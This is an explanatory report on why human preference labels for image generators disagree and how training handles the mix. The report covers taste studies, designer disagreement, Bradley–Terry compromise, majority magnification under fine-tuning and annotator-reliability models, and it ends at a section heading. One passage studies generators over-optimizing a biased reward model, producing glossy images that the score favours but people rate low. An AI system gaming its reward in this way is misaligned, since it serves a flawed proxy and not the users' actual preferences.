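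Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings. The table gives the results for the half of the group who followed their own taste:

| | Faces (2006) | Faces (2016) | Abstract paintings (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste, share of variation | 34% | 45% | 16% |
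| Private taste, share of variation | 33% | 26% | 47% |
| Error, share of variation | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| Estimated disagreement between two people | 37% | 33% | 44% |
| Estimated disagreement with oneself | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of disagreement from lasting differences | 42% | 37% | 46% |

Most of the remaining variation comes from people who give generally high or low ratings. This doesn't affect which of two images they prefer.

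Both studies report private taste as a share of all taste, private and shared. For faces, that share is about half in the first study and a little over a third in the second. For abstract paintings, it is about three quarters. These figures don't measure how much of the disagreement comes from taste, because they leave out error, which also causes disagreement, and include shared taste, which doesn't.

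The last three rows of the table are a conversion from ratings to choices. It assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that a person picks whichever image they would rate higher at that moment. Then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the two sets of judgments. For two people, r is shared taste divided by the sum of shared taste, private taste and error. For one person asked twice, private taste also belongs in the numerator, since it carries over. For the paintings, r is 0.19 between two people and 0.73 within one person, which gives agreement of 56% and 76%.

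The estimates of 33% and 37% disagreement for faces are close to the 34.7% that ImageReward measured for generated images. This makes faces a plausible guide, although the match could be a coincidence. The conversion may also exaggerate how often people contradict themselves, because they might be more consistent when comparing two images side by side than when rating them separately. Taste would then account for more of the disagreement.

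Memory could distort the results in the opposite direction. Someone who remembers giving a face a 5 may repeat the 5 to seem consistent, which makes their opinion look firmer than it is. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested this with 75 photographs, each given a name. People rated the photographs' beauty twice, and also tried to rate them from memory when shown only the names. Memory had a large effect when people rated a single image repeatedly, but with nine or more images it changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10%. It should therefore have had fairly little effect on Hönekopp's results, since his study used 77 faces and a week's delay.

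An annotator who works through thousands of images may be less consistent than a retest on a few dozen suggests. In the same experiments, the variance of people's repeated ratings grew in proportion to the number of images in the set raised to the power 0.15. If that pattern held, a set 100 times larger would double the variance. Pombo and colleagues also found that the order of the images didn't affect the variance as long as the images were diverse. This may not apply to Pick-a-Pic, where a user may see many similar pictures in a row.

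Telling people to set their own taste aside doesn't remove much of its effect. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their group to rate each picture as people in general would. The private share of taste fell from 74% to 68% for the paintings and from 36% to 27% for the faces. An instruction to "choose the image most people would like" might make labels a little more uniform, but annotators don't know other people's taste in abstract art very well.

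Average ratings can be stable even when people's tastes differ. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.98, while individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40. Hönekopp calculates that 80 people whose ratings correlate at just 0.10 would still produce averages with a reliability of 0.90. Similarly, a large vote can reliably identify the majority's favorite image without showing that the minority made a mistake.

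Some people disagree with the majority more often than others. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports that genes substantially influence how closely a person's preferences match the group's, but have only a small influence on which images they prefer. This is another reason to be wary of filters that remove annotators who often disagree with the majority.

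### Which images divide people most?

Agreement depends on what the images show. Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, found high agreement about real-world scenes but highly individual taste in abstract images. Their participants chose between pairs, so the study is closer to preference labeling than the rating studies are. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports that individuals' preferences were consistent, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement about abstract images. Vessel and Rubin's explanation is that people have similar associations with a familiar scene, while an abstract pattern can mean something different to each person.

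People also disagree about photographs of buildings, so familiar meaning can't be the whole explanation. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of image. People agreed strongly about faces and landscapes, but much less about artworks and the insides and outsides of buildings. Each person's own judgments were about equally consistent across all five kinds.

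These differences also appeared when people had to make an effort to express a preference. In one task, described in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people could keep an image on the screen for longer by pressing keys rapidly. Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes. Vessel suggests that people learn to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of them have more consequences in daily life, but the experiments did not test this hypothesis.

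Labelers should therefore agree more about portraits and landscapes than about abstract art or interiors. But the two images in a preference pair share a prompt, whereas these studies mostly compared images of different subjects. If both images show a beach at sunset, liking beaches gives a labeler no reason to prefer one. The choice then depends more on style and composition, and people may agree less about those than about whether a beach looks better than a parking lot.

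In Hönekopp's data, private taste made up a larger share of taste when the images were about equally good. It made up 84% among faces with middling average ratings and 35% among those with the highest and lowest. This was mainly because shared taste was only 0.13 on his scale among the middling faces, compared with 1.26 among the others. The amount of private taste hardly differed, at 0.64 and 0.68.

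Something similar may happen as image generators improve and obvious faults become rarer. But error also matters more when the images are close. If error was equally large in both groups of faces, the same conversion as before suggests that lasting differences in taste would cause about 40% of the disagreement in each group. People would disagree more about the middling faces, but a given disagreement about them would be no more likely to reflect taste than one about the other faces.

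### What designers disagree about

*DesignPref* comes closer to the labels used for training, although its images are app screens rather than pictures. Twenty designers each judged the same 600 pairs. The language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code for the screens, with four versions for each prompt. The designers had to pick a winner in each pair and say whether it was better or much better.

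On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of annotators, was 0.25. The designers disagreed on 37.6% of pairs, and chance would have produced 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 37.6/50 ≈ 0.25. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and was only 54% to 57% for login screens, cameras and media players.

The designers also disagreed about how much better the winner was. One chose the milder "better" for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%. A "much better" from the first designer means less than one from the second, so a developer who treats their answers as if they were on the same scale adds more noise.

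Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. GPT-5 sorted the explanations by theme. Some designers wanted a calm screen with a few options, while others wanted everything in view. Some found light themes trustworthy, and others found dark ones premium. They also disagreed about decorative photographs and about whether a screen should have one obvious button or show more features. In many cases, designers on both sides had noticed the same thing but had opposite preferences about it.

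People can make up reasons after the fact, so it matters whether they give similar reasons for different screens. Peng and colleagues checked this by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half at random and comparing each person's explanations across the halves. How much a person stressed readability over visual polish correlated at 0.92 between halves, and simplicity over completeness at 0.84. The correlations were lower for imagery (0.68) and for light or dark colors (0.53), where typically only seven people had given enough reasons to be included. This is good evidence that people have lasting priorities, though it comes from what they wrote rather than what they chose.

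The participants could revise their choices while writing their explanations, and they kept 92.7% of them. The 7.3% they changed is not a reliable measure of how often they would contradict themselves, because they could see their earlier answers, and someone with no real preference would have had little reason to change anything.

Some of the lasting differences may also come from uneven expertise. *DesignPref* requires at least a year of professional experience, but Peng and colleagues describe the group that produced the same figures as more varied, ranging from students who had completed an introductory course to people with design-related jobs.

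If differences in taste are real, a designer's own labels should also predict that designer's choices better than pooled labels do, and in *DesignPref* they did. The study fitted a separate scoring model to each designer, using 360 of that designer's labels, and tested it on pairs of screens left out of training. These personal models predicted 60.2% of choices correctly. A model trained on everyone's labels, 20 times as many, predicted 57.5%, and one trained on a pooled set the size of a single designer's predicted 56.7%.

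However, all of these models predicted choices poorly. Peng and colleagues' figures imply that individual choices matched the majority's about 70% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would easily have beaten the personal ones. The 2.7-point advantage shows that the labels contain personal taste, but these models are too inaccurate to measure how much.

A newer method from the same team made better use of the tastes people share. It correctly predicted 61.1% of a new person's choices before seeing any of them, and 62.1% after seeing eight. That gain is small, but in a live test with 12 new people, the screens it selected won about 60% of their comparisons with screens from three simpler methods.

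### Predicting one Pick-a-Pic user's choices

Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so the same kind of prediction is possible for generated pictures. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 631 of the dataset's most active users, set aside 50 choices by each, and tried to predict these from the same user's other choices.

Their method scores every image on 50 dimensions, which a network derives from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, color palette and mood. Each user has 50 weights, one for each dimension, and

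score for this user = weight 1 × dimension 1 + … + weight 50 × dimension 50

The method puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual, but also accounts for who is choosing. To avoid overfitting to a few labels, it starts from weights shared by all users and penalizes large individual deviations from them.

The model correctly predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices with personal weights and 69.5% with one shared set, so personal weights removed a quarter of the mistakes. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points whether users had supplied 11 to 20 training pairs or more than 60. Discarding every label that contradicts the average user would throw out many choices that fit the taste of the person who made them.

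Even a quarter may be too high an estimate of the share due to taste. The paper doesn't say whether each user's training and test pairs had separate prompts or images. Under Pick-a-Pic's replacement rule, the same winning picture can appear in both sets, so a model can do well by recognizing a picture the user has just picked. Even a user who always clicks left could appear to have consistent tastes. *DesignPref* kept all pairs with the same screen in the same set, and its gain from personal models was much smaller, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

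On the other hand, the model surely misses some taste. Fifty weights can't describe everything a person likes, and they can't represent a preference that depends on the subject, such as bright colors for cartoons but muted ones for portraits, unless the dimensions already capture it. Bai and colleagues also tried a similar method on five invented users with known tastes and no labeling errors, and it predicted about 90% of their choices from 100 labels. Real users were harder to predict, which makes sense if they are less consistent and have more complicated tastes.

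The team also used the personal weights to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 when making new images. An AI judge, given a description of each user's taste, preferred the steered images to the ordinary output 63.0% of the time. Four general measures of quality showed no consistent improvement, which suggests that the weights reflected individual taste more than general quality. But the users never saw these images, so the result depends on how well the AI judge predicted their preferences.

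### An estimate for generated images

The face and painting studies attribute 37% to 46% of disagreement to lasting differences between people. If the same share held for ImageReward's annotators, those differences would account for 13 to 16 of their 34.7 percentage points of disagreement, and the annotators would have contradicted themselves on roughly one pair in five.

Lasting differences between people probably account for a smaller share of the disagreement in anonymous crowds, because careless clicks add disagreement of their own. If one label in five were a random click, spread evenly across people, the same calculation would give 20% to 28%. For generated images in general, a fifth to a half is therefore a reasonable range. The part due to taste alone is smaller, because some people consistently miss faults such as extra fingers. Such faults hardly matter in photographs of faces or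 abstract paintings.

A developer could measure this directly and fairly cheaply by showing annotators 1,000 of their earlier pairs again after a week or more, and having a second person judge the same pairs. The repeated pairs would be mixed in with new ones, with left and right swapped. If people contradicted themselves on 20% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Swapping the sides would also expose anyone who always clicks left, because they would contradict themselves every time.

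## What does a model learn from people who want different things?

When people with different tastes label images, a model tends to learn a compromise or the majority's favorite, because it gives each image the same score for every viewer. Strong fine-tuning can then make nearly all of a generator's output match what only a modest majority prefers. Even one person's votes can give a model conflicting signals, because each vote covers composition, texture and everything else at once. Generators lose variety in style after preference training, but the clearest examples seem to come more from optimizing an imperfect score too strongly than from mixed tastes.

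### Lukewarm coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the compromise with a simulation in which one annotator loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee. For each label, one of them (the hot-coffee drinker 60% of the time) compares two coffees at random temperatures. The dataset records which coffee won but not who chose it. A model fitted to these labels as if they all came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

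A model can learn two favorites if they belong to the same person. Someone who likes iced and hot coffee but dislikes lukewarm will choose either one over lukewarm, so a score with two peaks fits their choices. When Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a single annotator with two favorites, the model learned both peaks. But if one person loves iced coffee and another loves hot, each will choose lukewarm over the other's favorite.

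Suppose a café sells five drinks. Half the customers rank them iced, lukewarm, half-frozen, hot, scalding. The other half rank them hot, lukewarm, scalding, iced, half-frozen. The table gives the share of the other four drinks that each drink beats:

| Drink | Iced-coffee fans | Hot-coffee fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-frozen | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Iced | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Lukewarm | 75% | 75% | 75% |
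| Hot | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Scalding | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Lukewarm ranks first because it is everyone's second choice. The average in the last column is the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed group's votes ranks the options by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels and that all pairs of options are compared equally often.

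Lukewarm coffee wins only because the menu includes two bad drinks, half-frozen and scalding coffee. Without them, the other three would each win half their comparisons and tie. An image's score likewise depends on which images it competed against, as well as on people's tastes.

A compromise between two tastes can also score lower than either one. Suppose some people prefer photographs and others prefer watercolors, but everyone thinks a mix of the two looks wrong. Both groups then rank the mix last, so it gets a low score and training doesn't push the model toward it.

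Dumoulin and colleagues found the same kind of compromise in text. One simulated annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and another preferred sentences of 30 to 50. The team trained a language model on 32,768 pairs, each labeled by one of the two annotators, chosen at random. The model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's preferences would suggest. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

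These annotators were language models with very strong preferences about length, so the effect is probably weaker in human labels. The researchers also separated the two coffee drinkers' tastes without knowing who gave each label, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### Why one score can't fit two groups

Even if everyone in two groups follows the Bradley–Terry model, their combined votes generally don't. Suppose half of all annotators care only about color and the other half only about composition. Image A has good color and composition, B has only good composition, and C has neither. For each annotator, the quality they care about adds 3 points to an image's score.

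| Comparison | Color half | Composition half | All labels | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 95% | 50% | 73% | 0.98 |
| B beats C | 50% | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |
| A beats C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.00 |

If A leads B by 0.98 and B leads C by 0.98, then A should lead C by 1.95 and win 88% of the time. A actually wins 95%, so no set of scores fits all three rows, however many labels the developer collects.

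The inconsistent gaps that random clicks cause are an example of the same problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who clicks at random is equivalent to an annotator who gives every image the same score, so a crowd with some careless members is also a mixed group.

Labels pooled from different people can still put images in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order matches people's average scores if each person's departures from the average are independent from image to image and follow the same distribution for every image (apart from some unusual distributions). Indecision may roughly meet these conditions, but lasting taste breaks both. Someone who loves anime will rate nearly every anime picture above its average score, and opinions will vary more about a divisive image than a bland one.

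Mixed groups can even produce preferences that go in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups rank a photograph, a painting and a sketch as follows:

- photograph, painting, sketch
- painting, sketch, photograph
- sketch, photograph, painting

Two thirds of people then prefer the photograph to the painting, two thirds prefer the painting to the sketch, and two thirds prefer the sketch to the photograph. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three the same score, which predicts an even split in every pair.

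In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite such cycles as a reason to avoid the Bradley–Terry model. They instead train a generator to make images that win comparisons against those from its previous version. But their example is rock-paper-scissors, which shows that cycles are possible, not that they are common among pictures. Dropping the Bradley–Terry model also doesn't protect people with minority tastes. If there are only two styles, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A, a generator wins the most comparisons by always drawing A.

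### How fine-tuning magnifies a majority

Suppose 60% of people prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model draws both styles equally often, the formula for the best possible generator gives

odds of A over B = e^(ln 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 and the generator draws A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and it draws A 98% of the time.

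| People who prefer A | Images in style A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on the reference model. If it draws A only 5% of the time, a 60% majority for A and β = 0.1 raise that share to 75%. Diffusion-DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without computing the scores first, although a training run may stop well short of it.

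Whether this hurts users depends partly on how many images they see. If everyone gets one image, magnifying the majority helps, because lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of people who get their preferred style from 52% to 60%. But image services often offer several pictures to choose from. With four images per prompt, the same change lowers the share of people who find at least one in their preferred style from 93% to 63%. Nearly all the losses fall on people who prefer B, whose chance drops from 87% to 7%.

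The gap would also be ln 1.5 if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time. Fine-tuning would magnify it just as much, and the generator would lose the same variety, but no group would consistently miss out on its favorite style.

### What votes leave out

A vote doesn't record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their votes mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but can do serious harm to students who need the money.

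Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point each when the chatbot leaves out the grant, and the other 20% lose 10 points each. The average user loses 1.2 points. If the minority lost only 0.1 points each, the average user would gain 0.78 points. The votes are 80 to 20 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which case applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always correctly rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

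The same could happen with images. Most people might slightly prefer a subway map in soft pastels, while people with poor color vision can't tell the lines apart. Asking whether an image is "better" or "much better" gives some idea of how strongly people feel, though the designers described earlier used those two answers very differently. Giving strong preferences more weight could also let a small group with extreme tastes have too much influence, and it would give people a reason to exaggerate.

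### One vote for several qualities

Labels can also conflict because people are judging different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't available to the model, including who the annotator was and what they were judging. They tested its effect on a dataset of chatbot answers in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

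A reward model trained only on real human labels for harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%. It was also less accurate than the helpfulness-only model at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions, at 68.2% compared with 72.6%.

Image annotators usually give one overall vote, so a single label can combine conflicting judgements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, describe two pictures of a cow and her calf eating grass. One follows the prompt and has a good composition but looks flat, while the other has better textures but follows the prompt less well. Diffusion-DPO pushes the generator towards every aspect of the winning picture, including its weaknesses.

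Liu and colleagues analyze this for one quality at a time, such as composition. Each label pushes the generator's parameters in the direction that makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. They compare this push with one towards whichever image has the better composition. If the winner has the better composition, the two pushes point the same way and the label counts as positive. Otherwise they point in opposite directions and the label counts as negative. The symbols are:

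- p_a is the share of pairs in which the winner has the better composition.
- p_c is the share in which the loser has the better composition, so p_a + p_c = 1 if there are no ties.
- m_a is the average strength of the push in the p_a pairs. The strength is the label's current weight in training times the squared length of the direction in which it pushes.
- m_c is the average strength of the push in the p_c pairs.

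The average push towards better composition is then p_a · m_a − p_c · m_c, and its variance from label to label satisfies

variance ≥ p_a · p_c · (m_a + m_c)²

The right-hand side is what the variance would be if every push in the p_a pairs equaled m_a and every push in the p_c pairs equaled −m_c. Any variation within either set makes the variance larger.

Suppose the loser has the better composition in 30% of pairs, and pushes in each direction have an average strength of 1. The average push is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the variance is at least 0.7 × 0.3 × 2² = 0.84. If no pairs conflicted, the average would be 1 and the variance could be as low as zero.

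| Conflicting pairs | m_a | m_c | Average push towards better composition | Variance at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.89 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that conflicting pushes make training unstable and lead to a worse result. This doesn't follow from the variance alone, which has the same lower limit whether 30% or 70% of pairs conflict, even though composition improves at 30% and gets worse at 70%. The average push determines the direction of training, and the variance mostly affects how many labels it takes to follow it reliably.

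Averaging over many labels removes much of the variance. If the variance is 0.84 and each training step uses 128 independent pairs, the standard deviation of the average push is about 0.08. An average push of 0.4 is about five standard deviations above zero, so a single step would almost never make composition worse.

The last row is more worrying because Diffusion-DPO gives more weight to labels to which the generator assigns low probability. Once the generator has learned to favor good composition, the conflicting labels may therefore have more influence on training than the others. If they have twice the influence, most of the progress on composition disappears even though only 30% of pairs conflict.

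If annotators care more about texture than composition, a generator that learns their preferences should sometimes sacrifice composition for texture, so slower progress on composition isn't necessarily a mistake. Only pairs in which one image has better texture and the other has better composition can show which quality annotators care about more. If the winner were better at both in every pair, the labels would show only that both qualities are good. Calling labels from pairs with such a trade-off noise makes sense only if the developer wants to improve each quality separately.

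It is also hard to tell how many pairs involve a conflict between qualities. Liu and colleagues count a pair in the second version of Pick-a-Pic as clean only if five reward models all agree with the human label, which leaves about 21% of the pairs. Some of the other 79% contain no real conflict, because reward models make mistakes. If each of the five agreed with the label 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree with it on only 17% of pairs. The team's fine-tuned models scored better after it filtered and relabeled the data, but this also removed other kinds of doubtful labels, which may explain some of the gain.

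### Pairs that differ in too many ways

When an image wins for its composition, training also pushes the generator towards that image's background, lighting and everything else. Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025), in *D-Fusion*, argue that such unrelated differences make it hard for a model to learn which features made an image win. If the better picture of a cat happens to include a red sofa, the label also rewards the sofa.

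Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, tested this with spelling. They used an image generator to draw a correctly spelled word and a misspelled one side by side on the same background, then split the picture into a winner and a loser. They used 300 such pairs to fine-tune SDXL, and also trained a version on pairs with different backgrounds. The table gives the results on 2,000 new prompts:

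| Model | Word error rate (lower is better) | Correctly drawn substrings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL without fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned, different backgrounds | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned, matching backgrounds | 0.65 | 0.09 |

With different backgrounds, fine-tuning didn't improve SDXL's spelling and may have made it slightly worse. The labels were correct because they came from the spelling itself, so careless clicks and differences in taste can't explain why the model learned so little from them.

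With only 300 pairs, some irrelevant features will appear more often in the winners by chance. Suppose there were 1,000 independent features, such as trees or blue light, each appearing in exactly one image of every pair. About 43 of them would appear in at least 56% or at most 44% of the winners, instead of the expected 50%. With 300,000 pairs, a comparable imbalance would be about 0.2 percentage points instead of 6. Irrelevant features should therefore do less harm in a dataset as large as Pick-a-Pic, unless they consistently correlate with winning.

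If a newer generator draws better hands and also uses warmer colors, its images will win more often, and the labels will favor warm colors as well as better hands. Pairs that differ only in the hands would fix this, but more labels from the same generators won't, because the two features always appear together.

### Choosing between two flawed images

A label records only that someone judged one image better than the other, not that it is good. Hu, Zhang and Kuang mention the choice between an image with only a monkey and one with only a sandwich. If the prompt asks for both, neither image is right, and a model learns little from the vote about how to draw them together.

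Such choices are common in Pick-a-Pic, where trained annotators found defects in about 90% of the images they examined. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winners from the dataset's second version with implausible details or unnatural colors. These labels may be correct, since the losing images could have been worse, but Diffusion-DPO still treats the winners as examples to follow.

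Diffusion-DPO doesn't require the generator to get better at reproducing the winner. In the earlier worked example, the winner's denoising error fell by 0.002 and the loser's rose by 0.001. The loss would be the same if the winner's error rose by 0.001 and the loser's by 0.004. In that case the generator would have moved away from both images, and the label doesn't determine what it moves towards.

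To give the generator clearer preferences to learn from, Chen, Deng and colleagues took professional photographs, had an old model redraw the most important parts badly, and labeled each original as the winner. Fine-tuned on only 512 such pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium scored competitively with models trained on ordinary preference labels. This doesn't show how much the clearer pairs helped, because the team had first trained the generators to make their output more like the photographs. The method also replaces the voters' preferences with the taste of photography websites, which the photographs reflect.

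### Does preference training narrow style?

Several methods that raise a generator's preference score also make its images look more alike. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show fine-tuned generators that give people similar faces and repeat the same styles, layouts and lighting across varied prompts. Many of the images are also overexposed. They test whether a generator can still produce particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting with a set of 3,200 prompts that ask for them.

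Chen, Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training on a reward model's scores raised other automatic measures of human preference but made the images more uniform in style. In the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, methods that learned directly from preference pairs often shifted the style of images, which is not quite the same as reducing their variety. The images became smoother or less textured without a balanced improvement in realism.

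Mixed tastes could cause some of this narrowing, since strong fine-tuning favors the style the majority prefers. But Chen, Hu and colleagues blame biases in their reward model, a later version of Wu and colleagues' model that tends to reward smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the generator responds to a prompt for a minimalist image with an oily, heavily rendered one, which the reward model scores highly even though a person gives it a low score.

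If most people like glossy images, a generator should make more of them when the prompt leaves the style open. But that majority taste doesn't easily explain a glossy image when the prompt asks for minimalism, because people judging images for that prompt should prefer a minimalist one. The bias could still have started with the labels. If annotators often chose a glossy picture over one that matched the prompt better, the reward model may have learned to score glossy images higher even when the prompt asks for another style.

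Chen, Hu and colleagues support their explanation by changing the reward. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, so they trained a general correction that works similarly. Generators fine-tuned with the corrected score kept more variety, and people also preferred their images. This suggests that the original score mismeasured at least some of what people like. If the loss of variety had only reflected what most people wanted, restoring it should have made the images less popular.

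Asking people to compare images from before and after fine-tuning would help identify the cause. If about 60% prefer the new style and the same minority keeps choosing the old one, the generator has probably magnified a majority taste. If most people prefer the old images even though the reward model scores the new ones higher, the generator has over-optimized the score. Making β larger wouldn't reveal the cause, because it limits both problems by keeping the generator closer to the reference model.

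Developers could also train one reward model on labels from people with similar tastes and another on the same number of labels from a mixed group, then fine-tune a generator with each. If both generators lost the same amount of variety, mixed tastes would be an unlikely cause of the loss.

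## Can training correct for noisy labels without knowing where the noise came from?

Training can only partly correct for noisy labels without knowing where the noise came from. Random mistakes point in different directions, so a training method can reduce the effect of many of them without knowing who made them. But it can confuse a mistake that most annotators share with a good label, or a sincere minority taste with a mistake. Each correction method therefore depends on an assumption about the source of the noise. Most of the evidence for these methods is scores from reward models, some of which also helped correct the labels.

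### What the labels can reveal

Suppose 78% of the votes on each of many pairs go to one image and 22% go to the other. Perhaps everyone prefers the same image but slips 22% of the time. Perhaps 56% of people always choose it and the other 44% click at random. Or perhaps 78% of people have one lasting taste and 22% have another. Two different people agree 66% of the time in all three cases, so the vote totals can't tell them apart. Asking people the same questions again can:

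| Explanation | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips 22% of the time | 66% | 66% |
| 44% of people click at random | 66% | 78% |
| Two lasting tastes | 66% | 100% |

In the second row, the 56% who pay attention always repeat their answer and the 44% who click at random repeat it half the time, so the overall repeat rate is 56% + 22% = 78%.

Each person's repeat rate also helps. If a site shows everyone 20 of their earlier pairs again, a random clicker will match about 10 of their old answers, and will match 17 or more only about once in 800 tries. The attentive people in the second row will match all 20, so the two groups are easy to separate. If everyone instead clicks at random 44% of the time, the repeat rate falls to 66%, and nobody can distinguish this inattention from honest slips.

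People who miss a flaw repeat their answers, and so do committed manipulators, so a repeat rate of 100% doesn't prove that people differ in taste. Known-answer tests catch a vandal who always picks the worse image, but catching a campaign for logos requires account data that shows, for example, a group of new accounts all voting the same way on one subject.

Developers who use Pick-a-Pic can do little of this, because a pair normally has one label and nobody asked the user again.

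### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If several people judge each pair, a developer can estimate how far to trust each of them. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979. It assumes that every question has one right answer and that each annotator has their own error rates. A simple version for image pairs works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
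2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving accurate annotators more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses image A and the other two choose B. The first vote multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other votes divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 4 to 1 for A, even though B has more votes.

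Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, adds a reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. For annotator k,

P(k chooses A over B) = η_k · σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η_k) · σ(s(B) − s(A))

Someone with η_k = 1 follows the common scores, someone with 0.5 clicks at random, and someone with 0 always prefers the opposite. The method can learn even from a vandal by reversing their votes.

Neither method works well when each pair has only one label. In Dawid–Skene, each annotator's label is then the majority label, so every annotator seems to be right every time. Crowd-BT can compare annotators through images that several of them judged, but Pick-a-Pic's users normally judged images made for their own prompts. If only one person has seen a set of images, reversing all the images' scores and changing that person's η from 1 to 0 leaves Crowd-BT's predictions the same, so it can't tell a careful user from a vandal.

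More votes fix that problem, but they don't help the model tell differences in taste from unreliability. Suppose 30% of pairs set a photograph against an anime picture, and most people prefer the photograph. An anime fan always chooses the anime picture but is right on 95% of the other pairs. Because the anime votes count as errors, the fan's estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 95%, or about 67%, and their votes get less than a quarter of the weight given to someone who is right 95% of the time. The model then partly ignores the fan's votes about extra fingers, even though they judge those as carefully as anyone. If every pair set a photograph against an anime picture, the fan's estimated accuracy would be near zero, and the model would count their votes for the anime pictures as evidence against them.

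### Keeping only near-unanimous pairs

Throwing out pairs that divide people avoids the need to model each annotator. Ma and colleagues did this for HPDv3 with the 95% "confidence" rule described earlier, which eight votes out of nine could satisfy. (Elsewhere they give the threshold as 90% agreement.)

Such a rule removes nearly all independent errors. If each of nine annotators is independently wrong 22% of the time, at least eight of them will agree on 38% of pairs, and only about one in 10,000 of the labels kept will be wrong. However, it takes about 24 votes to get each of those labels.

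The figures are the same if the 22% have different tastes. The original votes put the two images about 1.3 points apart in the Bradley–Terry model, but in the filtered data the majority's choice almost always wins. A model trained on the filtered data would learn that almost everyone prefers the same image, even though 22% of people prefer the other one.

HPDv3 also has a large exception to the rule, the 331,955 images that Ma and colleagues collected from Midjourney's Discord server. They used the choices of the people who generated the images as labels, without asking anyone else. These users knew what they wanted, but one careless click was enough to produce a label.

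Ma and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much it helped. They trained a CLIP network on the same data as their final model, and it correctly predicted 63.5% of HPDv3's test labels. The older HPSv2, also based on CLIP but trained on the previous dataset, predicted 65.3%. The final model, which uses a much larger vision-language model instead of CLIP, reached 76.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the better network.

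### Giving scores a margin of uncertainty

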